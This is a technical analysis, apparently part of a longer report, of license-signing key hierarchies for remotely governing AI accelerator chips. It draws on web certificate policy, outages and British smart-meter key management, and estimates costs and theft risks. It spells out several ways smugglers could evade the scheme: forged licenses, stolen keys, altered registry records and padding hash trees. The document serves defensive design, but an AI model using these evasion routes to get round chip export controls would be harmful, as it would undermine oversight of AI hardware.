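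The comparison works only on chips that send reports. At the next renewal, it would catch an owner who buys forged licenses for extra running time but still relies on genuine ones. If chips renew daily, $T_d$ could then be as short as a day. A smuggler who runs chips entirely on forged licenses needs nothing from the issuer and has no reason to report. The issuer sees only that those chips have stopped requesting licenses, which could also mean that they are broken, in storage or switched off. With daily licenses, the issuer can notice the missing requests within a day or two instead of three months, but somebody still has to look for the chips.

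The issuer should also compare the number of signatures its HSM has made with the number of licenses it approved. The comparison would reveal an intruder who had used the HSM for an hour, provided the intruder could not change the HSM's count, but not somebody signing elsewhere with a copied key.

### Shorter certificates on the web

The web is moving the same way, and far more people depend on its certificates than would ever depend on chip licenses. The limits come from the CA/Browser Forum, a group of certificate issuers and browser makers. CA/Browser Forum's *Ballot SC081v3* (2025) records that 25 issuers voted for shorter lifetimes, none voted against and five abstained. Apple, Google, Microsoft and Mozilla all voted in favor. CA/Browser Forum's *Latest Baseline Requirements* gives the dates:

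| Starting date | Maximum life of a new website certificate |
|---|---|
| Before 15 March 2026 | 398 days |
| 15 March 2026 | 200 days |
| 15 March 2027 | 100 days |
| 15 March 2029 | 47 days |

The first version of the rules, adopted in 2011, allowed 60 months.

The ballot's main argument for expiry is that revocation is unreliable. Revocation works only if the issuer acts, a status service publishes the change, and the browser looks it up. The rules already require issuers to revoke certificates within 24 hours in some circumstances, but the CA/Browser Forum acknowledges that this doesn't consistently happen. By contrast, it calls validity periods and their enforcement "incredibly reliable".

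Revocation should be even less reliable for smuggled AI chips than it is on the web, because the chips' owners can block the revocation message. But expiry is reliable on the web partly because browsers have clocks and their users generally want the protection, whereas the owner of a smuggled chip wants to evade it. The web is therefore good evidence that automatic renewal can work at a huge scale, but not that a chip will detect an expired certificate when its owner is trying to prevent that.

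The new limits apply to the certificates of individual websites, not to the intermediate certificates of the companies that issue them. They reduce the damage from a stolen website key, but someone who steals an issuer's key, the closer equivalent of a license-signing key, can keep signing new certificates until browsers stop trusting that issuer.

Lifetimes of about a week, as in the best case above, are less well tested. Let's Encrypt, a nonprofit issuer, offers six-day certificates, but its *Certificate Lifetime Rationale and Plans* states that the vast majority of its certificates still last 90 days. Let's Encrypt chose 90 days in 2015 because that was short enough to encourage automation but long enough for people to renew by hand. It is more comfortable with shorter lifetimes now that automated renewal is common, and it plans a maximum of 45 days by February 2028. Its *Decreasing Certificate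 Lifetimes to 45 Days* gives limiting the scope of a compromise as one reason for the change.

### When renewal fails

Short lifetimes give an issuer less time to fix its own mistakes. On 8 May 2026, Let's Encrypt stopped issuing certificates from 18:37 to 21:03 UTC because two of its new root certificates lacked a required field, according to Root.cz's *Let's Encrypt pozastavil dočasně vydávání certifikátů kvůli chybě* (2026). A 146-minute pause matters little to a website with weeks left on its certificate. But if 5 million chips had daily licenses that expired at times spread evenly over the day, and each chip requested a new license only when the old one expired, about 507,000 of them would have stopped during the pause.

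Chips can keep working through an issuer outage by renewing early. If a full allowance lasts $L$ days and the chip tops it up every $R$ days, the chip can always survive an outage of up to $L - R$ days. A three-day allowance topped up daily covers two days without an issuer. Each extra day of cover also gives a thief an extra day, so this allowance adds two days to the exposure window, making it ten days with a seven-day certificate.

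Petrie recommends licenses that last for days, so that operators have time to restore communication by another route. Petrie and Aarne write that a chip needing a new license every three months can run for that long without following a new rule, but that very frequent renewals burden its operator.

Outages can also be deliberate. Computers find websites through the domain name system (DNS), and keep each address for a period that the website's owner chooses. In 2016, attackers overwhelmed Dyn, a company that provided addresses for many large sites. *Decoupling DNS Update Timing from TTL Values* (2024) reports that sites with short periods, including Twitter, Netflix and CNN, were affected almost immediately. An attacker could similarly stop AI chips by flooding the license issuer's servers, without stealing a key, and the attack would work sooner if the licenses expired quickly.

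Most certificate outages have more mundane causes. In early 2026, an expired certificate took down the Australian Senate's live record of proceedings for six hours. According to iTnews' *Errant security certificate behind six-hour Senate web service outage* (2026), the certificate was registered to a former employee with a provider the parliament did not normally use, and nobody had documented it. On 31 August 2026, some customers lost access to Microsoft 365. Born's Tech and Windows World's *EX1464935* (2026) attributes this to an expired certificate, based on error messages, and reports that Microsoft confirmed at least one outage. If a chip issuer forgot to renew an intermediate certificate, every chip in a partition would stop when its allowance ran out.

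*The Human-Machine Identity Blur* (2025) reports that 72% of organizations had a certificate outage in the previous year, and that the share of teams with weekly outages rose from 12% in 2022 to 45% in 2025. These second-hand survey figures deserve caution. The paper also dates the 47-day limit a year too early.

Revocation also causes outages. Antipov's *403 643 сертификата — в мусор* (2026) reports that the issuer GoDaddy withdrew 403,643 certificates in October 2026 because of an error in its documentation, and that browsers began warning visitors away from government sites. One affected company, whose notice is copied in Pingoru's *SSL Certificate for etailsolutions.com Revoked* (2026), described the problem as purely a matter of compliance, but still had to obtain and install a replacement certificate. Chips with daily licenses would recover more easily, because a replacement intermediate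 certificate could arrive with the next license.

Frequent renewal is unsafe for one of Petrie's designs, the block that checks licenses without cryptography. Each license reveals 50 of the block's 10,000 secret bits to the owner, so Petrie suggests monthly licenses for these blocks. With daily licenses, the owner would know about 84% of the bits after a year. A forger would then have to guess only about eight of the 50 bits in a typical license, which takes around 250 tries, or four minutes with the one-second delay Petrie proposes. If the chip also has blocks with daily licenses, using monthly licenses for these blocks does not lengthen the exposure window, because the chip stops when the daily licenses run out.

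### Air-gapped data centers

Some owners keep their data centers disconnected from outside networks (air-gapped) to protect their models. Petrie and Aarne suggest delivering licenses to these sites through data diodes, which are one-way links that would let data in but not out.

An inward link alone is enough for licenses with serial numbers, because the issuer can sign them without receiving anything from the chip. Licenses that answer a nonce also need a way to send the nonce out, either over a second link or on a storage drive carried by courier. The predictable nonces in Petrie's alternative block would need only the inward link, but a thief could predict them too.

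Suppose a courier visits an air-gapped site once a week, collects the chips' nonces and brings back the licenses on the next visit. Each license must last at least seven days, or 14 if the site is to survive one missed visit. The certificate must outlast the journey, or it might expire before the license arrives. With a 14-day certificate and 14-day licenses, the exposure window is 28 days, compared with eight in the best case for connected chips. An issuer could use a separate intermediate key for air-gapped sites, so that only chips at those sites accept the longer terms.

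A power cut would be worse than a missed visit. Petrie's blocks restart with no allowance and generate new nonces, so licenses already on their way would no longer match them. The data center would have to wait for the courier to take the new nonces to the issuer and return with new licenses.

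## What the hierarchy costs to run for millions of accelerators

Each limit described so far adds keys that somebody has to create, guard, use and replace. Petrie's papers don't estimate the cost. The example below combines the limits for a fleet of 5 million chips. Its structure, key counts and certificate lifetimes are assumptions.

### A worked hierarchy for 5 million chips

Every chip has three hardwired root public keys and accepts a certificate for an intermediate key only if two of them have signed it. The root keys certify five intermediate keys, one per facility. Each intermediate key certifies the issuing keys of ten partitions. An issuing key signs daily licenses for the 100,000 chips in its partition. The manufacturer assigned chips to partitions at random and recorded each chip's partition number in its fuses.

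Certificates for intermediate keys last 91 days, and certificates for issuing keys last seven days. Chips get the date from time servers, which sign with a separate key. The manufacturer has its own keys for signing firmware and certifying device keys.

| Key | Each one signs | Location | Chips exposed by its theft | Powers gained | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Root (3) | 5 certificates a quarter | Vaults in three countries | None with one key, 5 million with two | Certifying any intermediate key | Life of the chip |
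| Intermediate (5) | 10 certificates a week | An offline HSM at each facility | 1 million | Certifying issuing keys for ten partitions | 92 days |
| Issuing (50) | 1.2 licenses a second | An HSM behind a server | 100,000 | Signing licenses | 8 days |
| Time (1) | 58 dates a second | HSMs at all five facilities | 5 million | Making expired certificates look current | Life of the chip |
| Factory (10) | 100,000 device certificates a year | An HSM on each production line | No real ones | Certifying fake chips | Until verifiers reject the key |
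| Device (5 million) | One attestation a day | The chip | One | Impersonating that chip | Until somebody notices |
| Firmware (1) | A few releases a year | The manufacturer's HSM | Any that install the thief's firmware | Disabling chips and falsifying reports | Until a fuse in each chip revokes the key |

The times for intermediate and issuing keys are the certificate's lifetime plus one day for the last license. A stolen issuing key exposes at most 0.8 million chip-days, a stolen intermediate key 92 million, and two stolen root keys about 9.1 billion.

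Only 50 issuing keys are in use at once, but weekly replacement means creating 2,600 a year.

### The signing load

The table assumes one signature per license and one license per chip. In the 2025 off-switch, however, every security block needs its own license. The figures that Petrie uses, 1,000 blocks on each of a million chips and two licenses a day, come to

$$\frac{1{,}000 \times 1{,}000{,}000 \times 2}{86{,}400} \approx 23{,}000 \text{ signatures per second}$$

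With one license per block per day, the 5 million chips in the worked example would need about 58,000 signatures a second, or 1,160 from each issuing key.

Manufacturers advertise roughly 10,000 to 20,000 elliptic-curve signatures a second for their fastest network HSMs. Two or three would cover Petrie's figures, and each of the 50 issuers would need only one, plus a spare. With 10,000 blocks on each chip, every issuer would have to sign about 11,600 times a second, which could use all the capacity of a fast HSM.

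The load is much higher after a power failure. A data center with 100,000 chips would then need 100 million licenses at once. If all the chips belonged to one partition and its HSM signed 2,000 licenses a second, the last chips would wait 14 hours. Spreading the chips at random over 50 issuers would cut the wait to about 17 minutes.

### One signature for a thousand nonces

A hash tree, also called a Merkle tree, lets one signature cover all the nonces on a chip. This fits Petrie's design, though he doesn't propose it.

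1. Each of the chip's blocks generates a nonce.
2. A controller on the chip hashes every nonce, then hashes the results together in pairs, and repeats until a single hash $r$ is left. With 1,024 nonces, this takes ten rounds of pairing.
3. The controller sends $r$ to the issuer, which signs it.
4. The controller gives each block the signature and the ten hashes that connect the block's nonce to $r$.
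5. The block recomputes $r$ from its own nonce and checks the signature.

If $n$ is the block's nonce and $y_1, \ldots, y_{10}$ are the hashes it receives, the block computes

$$x_0 = H(n), \qquad x_j = H(x_{j-1} \,\|\, y_j)$$

with the two halves swapped where the block's branch is on the right. It accepts the license if $\mathrm{Verify}(pk, x_{10}, s)$ is valid. The controller doesn't have to be trustworthy, because it can't feasibly find hashes that connect $r$ to a nonce that was not in the tree.

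The whole fleet then needs 58 signatures a second instead of 58,000. After a power failure, an HSM that signs 2,000 times a second could relicense 100,000 chips in under a minute, even if they were all in one partition. The time server can sign the date together with $r$, so the blocks don't need separate dates. Each chip also sends 32 bytes per request instead of the 10 kilobytes that Petrie estimates, which leaves much less room for smuggling data out of an air-gapped site.

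In return, each block needs a circuit that computes hashes. A compact circuit for SHA-256, a standard hash function, takes very roughly 10,000 logic gates, about as many as the signature checker. Petrie doesn't specify whether his 9,000-gate checker already includes one. If it doesn't, the block would double in size, and 1,000 blocks would take up about 0.1% of an H100 instead of 0.05%.

The issuer also can't see how many nonces are in the tree it approves. An owner could build a tree with 20 rounds of pairing, put a million nonces in it, and run 1,000 chips on one license. To stop this, each block should accept only a path of exactly ten hashes. Even then, a chip with 1,000 blocks leaves 24 places free in a tree of 1,024, so an owner could use the free places in the trees of 42 licensed chips to run one extra chip. A designer can prevent this by putting exactly 1,024 blocks on each chip.

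### Enrollment, resale and repair

The manufacturer has to enroll each chip before selling it. To do this, the manufacturer burns the partition number into the chip, has the chip generate its device key, certifies that key, and sends the regulator a record with the chip's ID, public key and partition. The record must later include the chip's owner, server and site.

The manufacturer often won't know who will buy a chip when it makes it. FIDO Alliance (2022), an industry group that writes authentication standards, describes a protocol that addresses this problem for internet-connected devices. The manufacturer makes every device the same way, and each device receives the credentials for its owner's platform later. An AI chip with a random partition number could work similarly, since nothing in its fuses depends on the buyer.

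When an owner resells a chip, the buyer and seller could both sign a transfer, and the regulator would update the chip's recorded owner and site. The chip would keep its partition and issuer.

Repairs are more complicated. All eight chips in a server should share a partition to limit disruption, so a replacement chip must come from the same partition. A repair depot would need to stock chips from all 50 partitions or accept servers that depend on two issuers. Somebody also has to mark the broken chip as retired, then update the record again if the manufacturer refurbishes the chip and sends it to another customer.

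All this data fits on one disk, even after five years. At an assumed kilobyte per chip, the records take up 5 gigabytes. Logging every daily license at 200 bytes each adds a gigabyte a day, or 1.8 terabytes over five years.

Petrie argued in 2024 that the work for owners would be modest, since he expects only occasional reporting and license entry, most of it automated. He also notes that large companies own most AI chips, which helps with license requests but doesn't ensure that the records behind them are right.

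### Why wrong records are the likely difficulty

Suppose the manufacturer enrolls a million new chips a year, repairs replace 5% of the fleet, and 10% changes owner or site. The regulator then processes 1.75 million changes a year. If 1% contain a mistake, the registry gets 17,500 wrong entries a year, or about 48 a day. These rates are assumptions, because no chip registry of this kind exists.

| Wrong entry | Effect on an honest owner | What a smuggler could gain |
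|---|---|---|
| Partition number | The issuer signs with a key the chip rejects, so the chip stops | Nothing |
| Device public key | The chip fails its identity check | With a substituted key, other hardware can answer for the chip |
| Owner | The buyer's license requests fail | A front company can keep requesting licenses |
| Site | The chip fails its location check | A diverted chip passes |
| Status | A repaired chip stays off | A chip recorded as scrapped drops out of audits |

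A smuggler who can change a record doesn't need to steal a key, because the issuer will sign genuine licenses for the diverted chips. Honest mistakes in the records also help the smuggler, because if owners often complain that wrong entries have stopped their chips, the regulator's staff will get used to overriding the records.

Mistakes in the records also weaken audits. If a smuggler has diverted 20,000 of the 5 million chips, inspectors who check 750 chips at random have a 95% chance of finding at least one missing, and would find three on average. But if nobody corrected wrong entries for five years, up to 1.75% of the chips could have wrong records. The same inspection might then flag another 13 chips because of those errors, and inspectors would have to investigate all 16 to identify the three that were diverted.

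Correcting 17,500 entries a year at two hours each would take about 20 people. Keeping two people on duty day and night at each of the five facilities would take about 50 more, and inspections would take perhaps another ten. At $200,000 each, the 80 employees would cost $16 million a year, or $3.20 per chip. A governed chip might sell for $30,000, so its price would hardly change even if staffing cost several times as much. These figures leave out the owners' staff and the cost of chips that stop by mistake.

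### Losing a key

A fire, a broken HSM or a saboteur can destroy a key. In the worked hierarchy, losing an issuing key does little harm, because the facility's intermediate key can certify a replacement. If that happens before the day's licenses run out, no chip stops. The issuing keys therefore don't need backups, which leaves fewer copies to steal. Chips also keep working if one root key is lost, since the other two are enough. If a second is lost, the whole fleet stops within 92 days.

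Permanently losing a license key is more dangerous if the factory hardwires a separate key for each partition with no root key above it, because no other key can keep that partition's 100,000 chips running. At $30,000 a chip, the loss would leave $3 billion of hardware unusable.

The table shows how backups affect the risk of losing 50 such keys or having them stolen. It assumes that each copy independently has a 1% chance of being destroyed and a 1% chance of being stolen each year. In the last row, the owner splits the backup into five separately stored shares, any three of which can rebuild the key. Each share has the same risks as a full copy.

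| Copies of each key | At least one partition loses its key for good | A thief gets at least one key |
|---|---|---|
| One | 39.5% | 39.5% |
| Two | 0.5% | 63.4% |
| Three | 0.005% | 77.9% |
| One, plus a split backup | 0.0005% | 39.5% |

Full backups nearly eliminate accidental loss but make theft much more likely. A split backup adds almost nothing to the risk of theft because a thief needs three shares. But splitting the backup doesn't protect the working copy, and faulty software that erased every share would still strand the chips.

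### Smart meters and the remote off switch

Smart electricity meters are the closest large-scale comparison. Energy companies have installed tens of millions of them, and many contain a switch that can cut off a household's power remotely. The main difference from licensed chips is that an ordinary meter supplies power until it receives a command to stop, so a stolen key is more useful for causing blackouts than for getting free electricity. Prepayment meters are closer to licensed chips because they stop when their credit runs out.

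*Who controls the off switch?* (Anderson and Fuloria, 2010) describes an attacker who takes over a country's central control system and tells every electricity meter to cut the power. A second command changes the meters' keys, so the energy company can't switch them back on. Electricians and householders have to bypass the meters by hand, and replacing them all takes years. The second command resembles a flexHEG update that replaces the list of signers.

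They also note that criminals had already stolen a machine that issued credit for prepayment meters and used it to sell electricity at a discount. A thief might sell licenses from a stolen issuer in the same way. Their later survey, *Smart meter security* (2011), reports that customers in Soweto found that their prepayment meters jumped to maximum credit when the voltage fell to between 160 and 180 volts. The utility had to replace 55,000 meters. An AI chip's usage meter could have a similar flaw, so designers should test it at abnormal voltages before hardwiring it.

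To recover from a stolen company key, Anderson and Fuloria first consider putting the public keys of all six large British energy companies in every meter. If thieves stole one company's key, its customers could move to another company, which would take control of their meters. But a thief with any of the six keys could then take over every meter in the country. They suggest requiring two companies, or a company and the regulator, to approve each takeover.

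The regulator could also keep its key in equipment that normally allows only a few thousand takeovers a day. This limit would slow an attacker, but also slow the repair just as much. At 3,000 a day, moving one company's 4 million customers would take more than three and a half years, so someone needs the power to lift the limit, and that power needs protection too.

The preferred starting point in one proposal for energy meters is to put two keys in each meter. The manufacturer's ordinary key certifies the energy companies' keys and software updates. If someone steals it, a backup key, different for each country, can replace it. Under the proposal, the backup would stay in a bank vault and be released only if the regulator applied to a court. For AI chips, a separate backup key for each region would similarly limit the damage if somebody stole one.

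Some of their proposals reduce what a stolen key can do:

- Meters could wait 14 days before a switch to prepayment takes effect, so that an attack becomes visible before it does any harm.
- A button on the meter could release a reserve of about 20 kilowatt-hours. A licensed chip could have a similar reserve, but a smuggler would use it too.
- During shortages, companies could raise prices instead of cutting people off, which removes most of the need for a remote switch.

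Replacing 100 million European meters might cost $20 billion and take five years, according to the 2011 survey. That is $200 a meter, whereas one stranded AI chip could cost 150 times as much. A household can also restore power by bypassing a dead meter, while Petrie's security blocks are meant to make bypassing a chip's license check impractical.

### The keys in British meters

Britain divided powers more finely. DCC, the company that built and operates the country's smart meter network, passes commands from energy companies to meters. According to Smart Energy Code Company's *MP129 'Allowing the use of CNSA variant for ECDSA'*, an electricity meter has eleven slots for other organizations' public keys. Each key's slot determines what the meter will accept from that key. The main slots are as follows.

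| Holder of the key | What the meter accepts | Closest equivalent for an AI chip |
|---|---|---|
| Root | Certificates | Root key |
| Recovery | Commands that replace keys | Backup key |
| Energy supplier | Critical commands, such as cutting off the supply | Partition issuing key |
| Network operator | Commands that replace its own keys | None |
| Change-of-supplier party | Commands that replace keys | A key for moving chips between partitions |
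| Access control broker | An authentication code on the commands it passes on | A second organization that approves licenses |

A meter rejects a command if the sender's role isn't allowed to give it, so an attacker with a network operator's key can't cut off the power. Smart Energy Code Company's *SEC Schedule 8 GB Companion Specification* also requires a separate counter for each role and type of command, to stop attackers from replaying old commands. An attacker who used up one counter by sending the highest possible number could block only that type of command from that role.

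In the smart meter system, each supplier's customers form a partition, and meters routinely move between partitions because households can change supplier. The interim chair of a parliamentary committee, quoted in ITPro's *Government's smart meter project could be a security risk*, complained that early meters could lose their smart functions after a switch. In the newer system, the change-of-supplier party can move any meter, so its key works across every partition. An AI chip regulator can avoid creating such a key by permanently fixing each chip's partition.

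DCC also counts commands. Smart Energy Code Company's *Threshold Anomaly Detection* defines limits for each user, for all users together and for values inside certain messages. When traffic exceeds a limit, DCC holds the messages centrally instead of sending them to meters, according to Smart Energy Code Company's *SECMP0008 MR Attachment A Solution Document and Legal Text*. Some limits only trigger a warning. Because meters also check the broker's code, someone who steals a supplier's signing key still has to get commands past DCC.

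How well this works depends on the limit and the counting period. DCC's *ECOS ADT User Guidelines* (2023) made a 24-hour counting period compulsory for request type 6.23, which transfers a meter to a new supplier. The guidelines' sample entry sets the limit at 999,999, which is presumably a placeholder and would stop very few attacks.

For AI chips, a daily limit would protect better against mass shutdowns than against smuggling, because a mass shutdown requires millions of commands. A smuggler with 20,000 chips spread over 50 partitions needs only 400 extra licenses a day from each issuer, which is 0.4% of its normal traffic. The issuer would have to compare each license with its records to notice the extra ones.

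Recovering Britain's smart meters after a key theft depends on those records. DCC can't use the recovery key, or a further contingency key, until a committee approves. Smart Energy Code Company's *SMKI Recovery Key Guidance* requires the committee to consider the effect on consumers, the cost of replacing meters and the risk that using the backup key will expose it to theft. The affected company must supply a file listing each meter's ID, the certificate involved and the slot it occupies. The guidance warns that without this information nobody can recover the meters.

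The UK government's *Inventory Enrolment and Withdrawal Procedures* (2015) makes DCC responsible for keeping an up-to-date inventory of meters, but using only the information others give it. Mistakes have been serious enough to change the rules. Smart Energy Code Company's *SMKI Document Set Review Conclusions* recommended allowing recovery operations for purposes other than thefts, such as correcting wrong certificates. By September 2021, the guidance let the committee use the recovery key, which was meant for emergencies, to replace wrongly entered data on meters when the ordinary keys couldn't.

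Backups have added complications. The contingency keys are encrypted, and Smart Energy Code Company's *Relevant Private Key* includes the key that encrypts them among those covered by the recovery procedure. In March 2023, officials corrected a discrepancy in the order of the procedure's written steps, according to Smart Energy Code Company's *Further changes from the review of the SMKI and DCCKI Document Set*. The committee has committed to rehearsing recovery at least once a year, and an AI chip regulator would need to do the same.

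### Where extra keys stop paying

Extra partitions help only if they keep a smuggler below a dangerous number of working chips, which Petrie sets at 10,000. For a smuggler with 20,000 diverted chips, ten randomly assigned partitions are enough. Each key unlocks about 2,000 of those chips, so the smuggler would need five keys to reach 10,000, and the chance that thieves independently steal five of the ten keys in a year is about two in 100 million.

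A larger number of diverted chips would change the answer. The table assumes 200,000 diverted chips, or 4% of the fleet, and a 1% yearly risk of theft for each key. The last column assumes that a stolen key works for eight days, so the smuggler has to obtain enough keys within about a week.

| Partitions | At least one theft in a year | Smuggler can run 10,000 chips, keys valid all year | The same, keys replaced weekly |
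|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| 10 | 9.6% | 9.6% | 9.6% |
| 50 | 39.5% | 1.4% | 0.003% |
| 200 | 86.6% | 0.004% | Practically zero |

Ten partitions are worse than one here, because a single key still unlocks 20,000 chips, which is enough for the smuggler, and there are ten keys to steal. With 50 partitions, the smuggler needs three keys, and weekly replacement makes it very unlikely that all three will work at once. Using 200 partitions would reduce the total risk by almost nothing, because the 0.1% yearly risk of a shared failure is already much larger than the 0.003% risk of such a theft with 50. It would also require creating 10,400 issuing keys a year instead of 2,600, and dealing with about two thefts a year instead of one every two years.

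The five intermediate keys are harder to justify. If each has a 1% yearly chance of theft, they add an expected 4.6 million chip-days of exposure a year, compared with 0.4 million for all 50 issuing keys. They let a facility replace an issuing key within hours, but the root keys' holders could make that possible without them by certifying a spare issuing key for each partition every quarter, along with the 13 weekly ones. If the spares carried the same risk as the keys in use, they would add another 0.4 million chip-days. The intermediate keys are therefore the better choice only if each has less than about a 0.09% yearly chance of theft. Keeping them in an offline HSM might reduce the risk that far, but nobody has data to confirm it.

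The 1,000 blocks and the 10,000-chip threshold come from Petrie. The theft rates, error rates, staffing, prices and number of diverted chips are assumptions, and the number of diverted chips affects the answer most. If smugglers had a million diverted chips, each of 50 keys would unlock 20,000 of them, and the regulator would need more than 200 partitions to force a smuggler to steal three keys at once.
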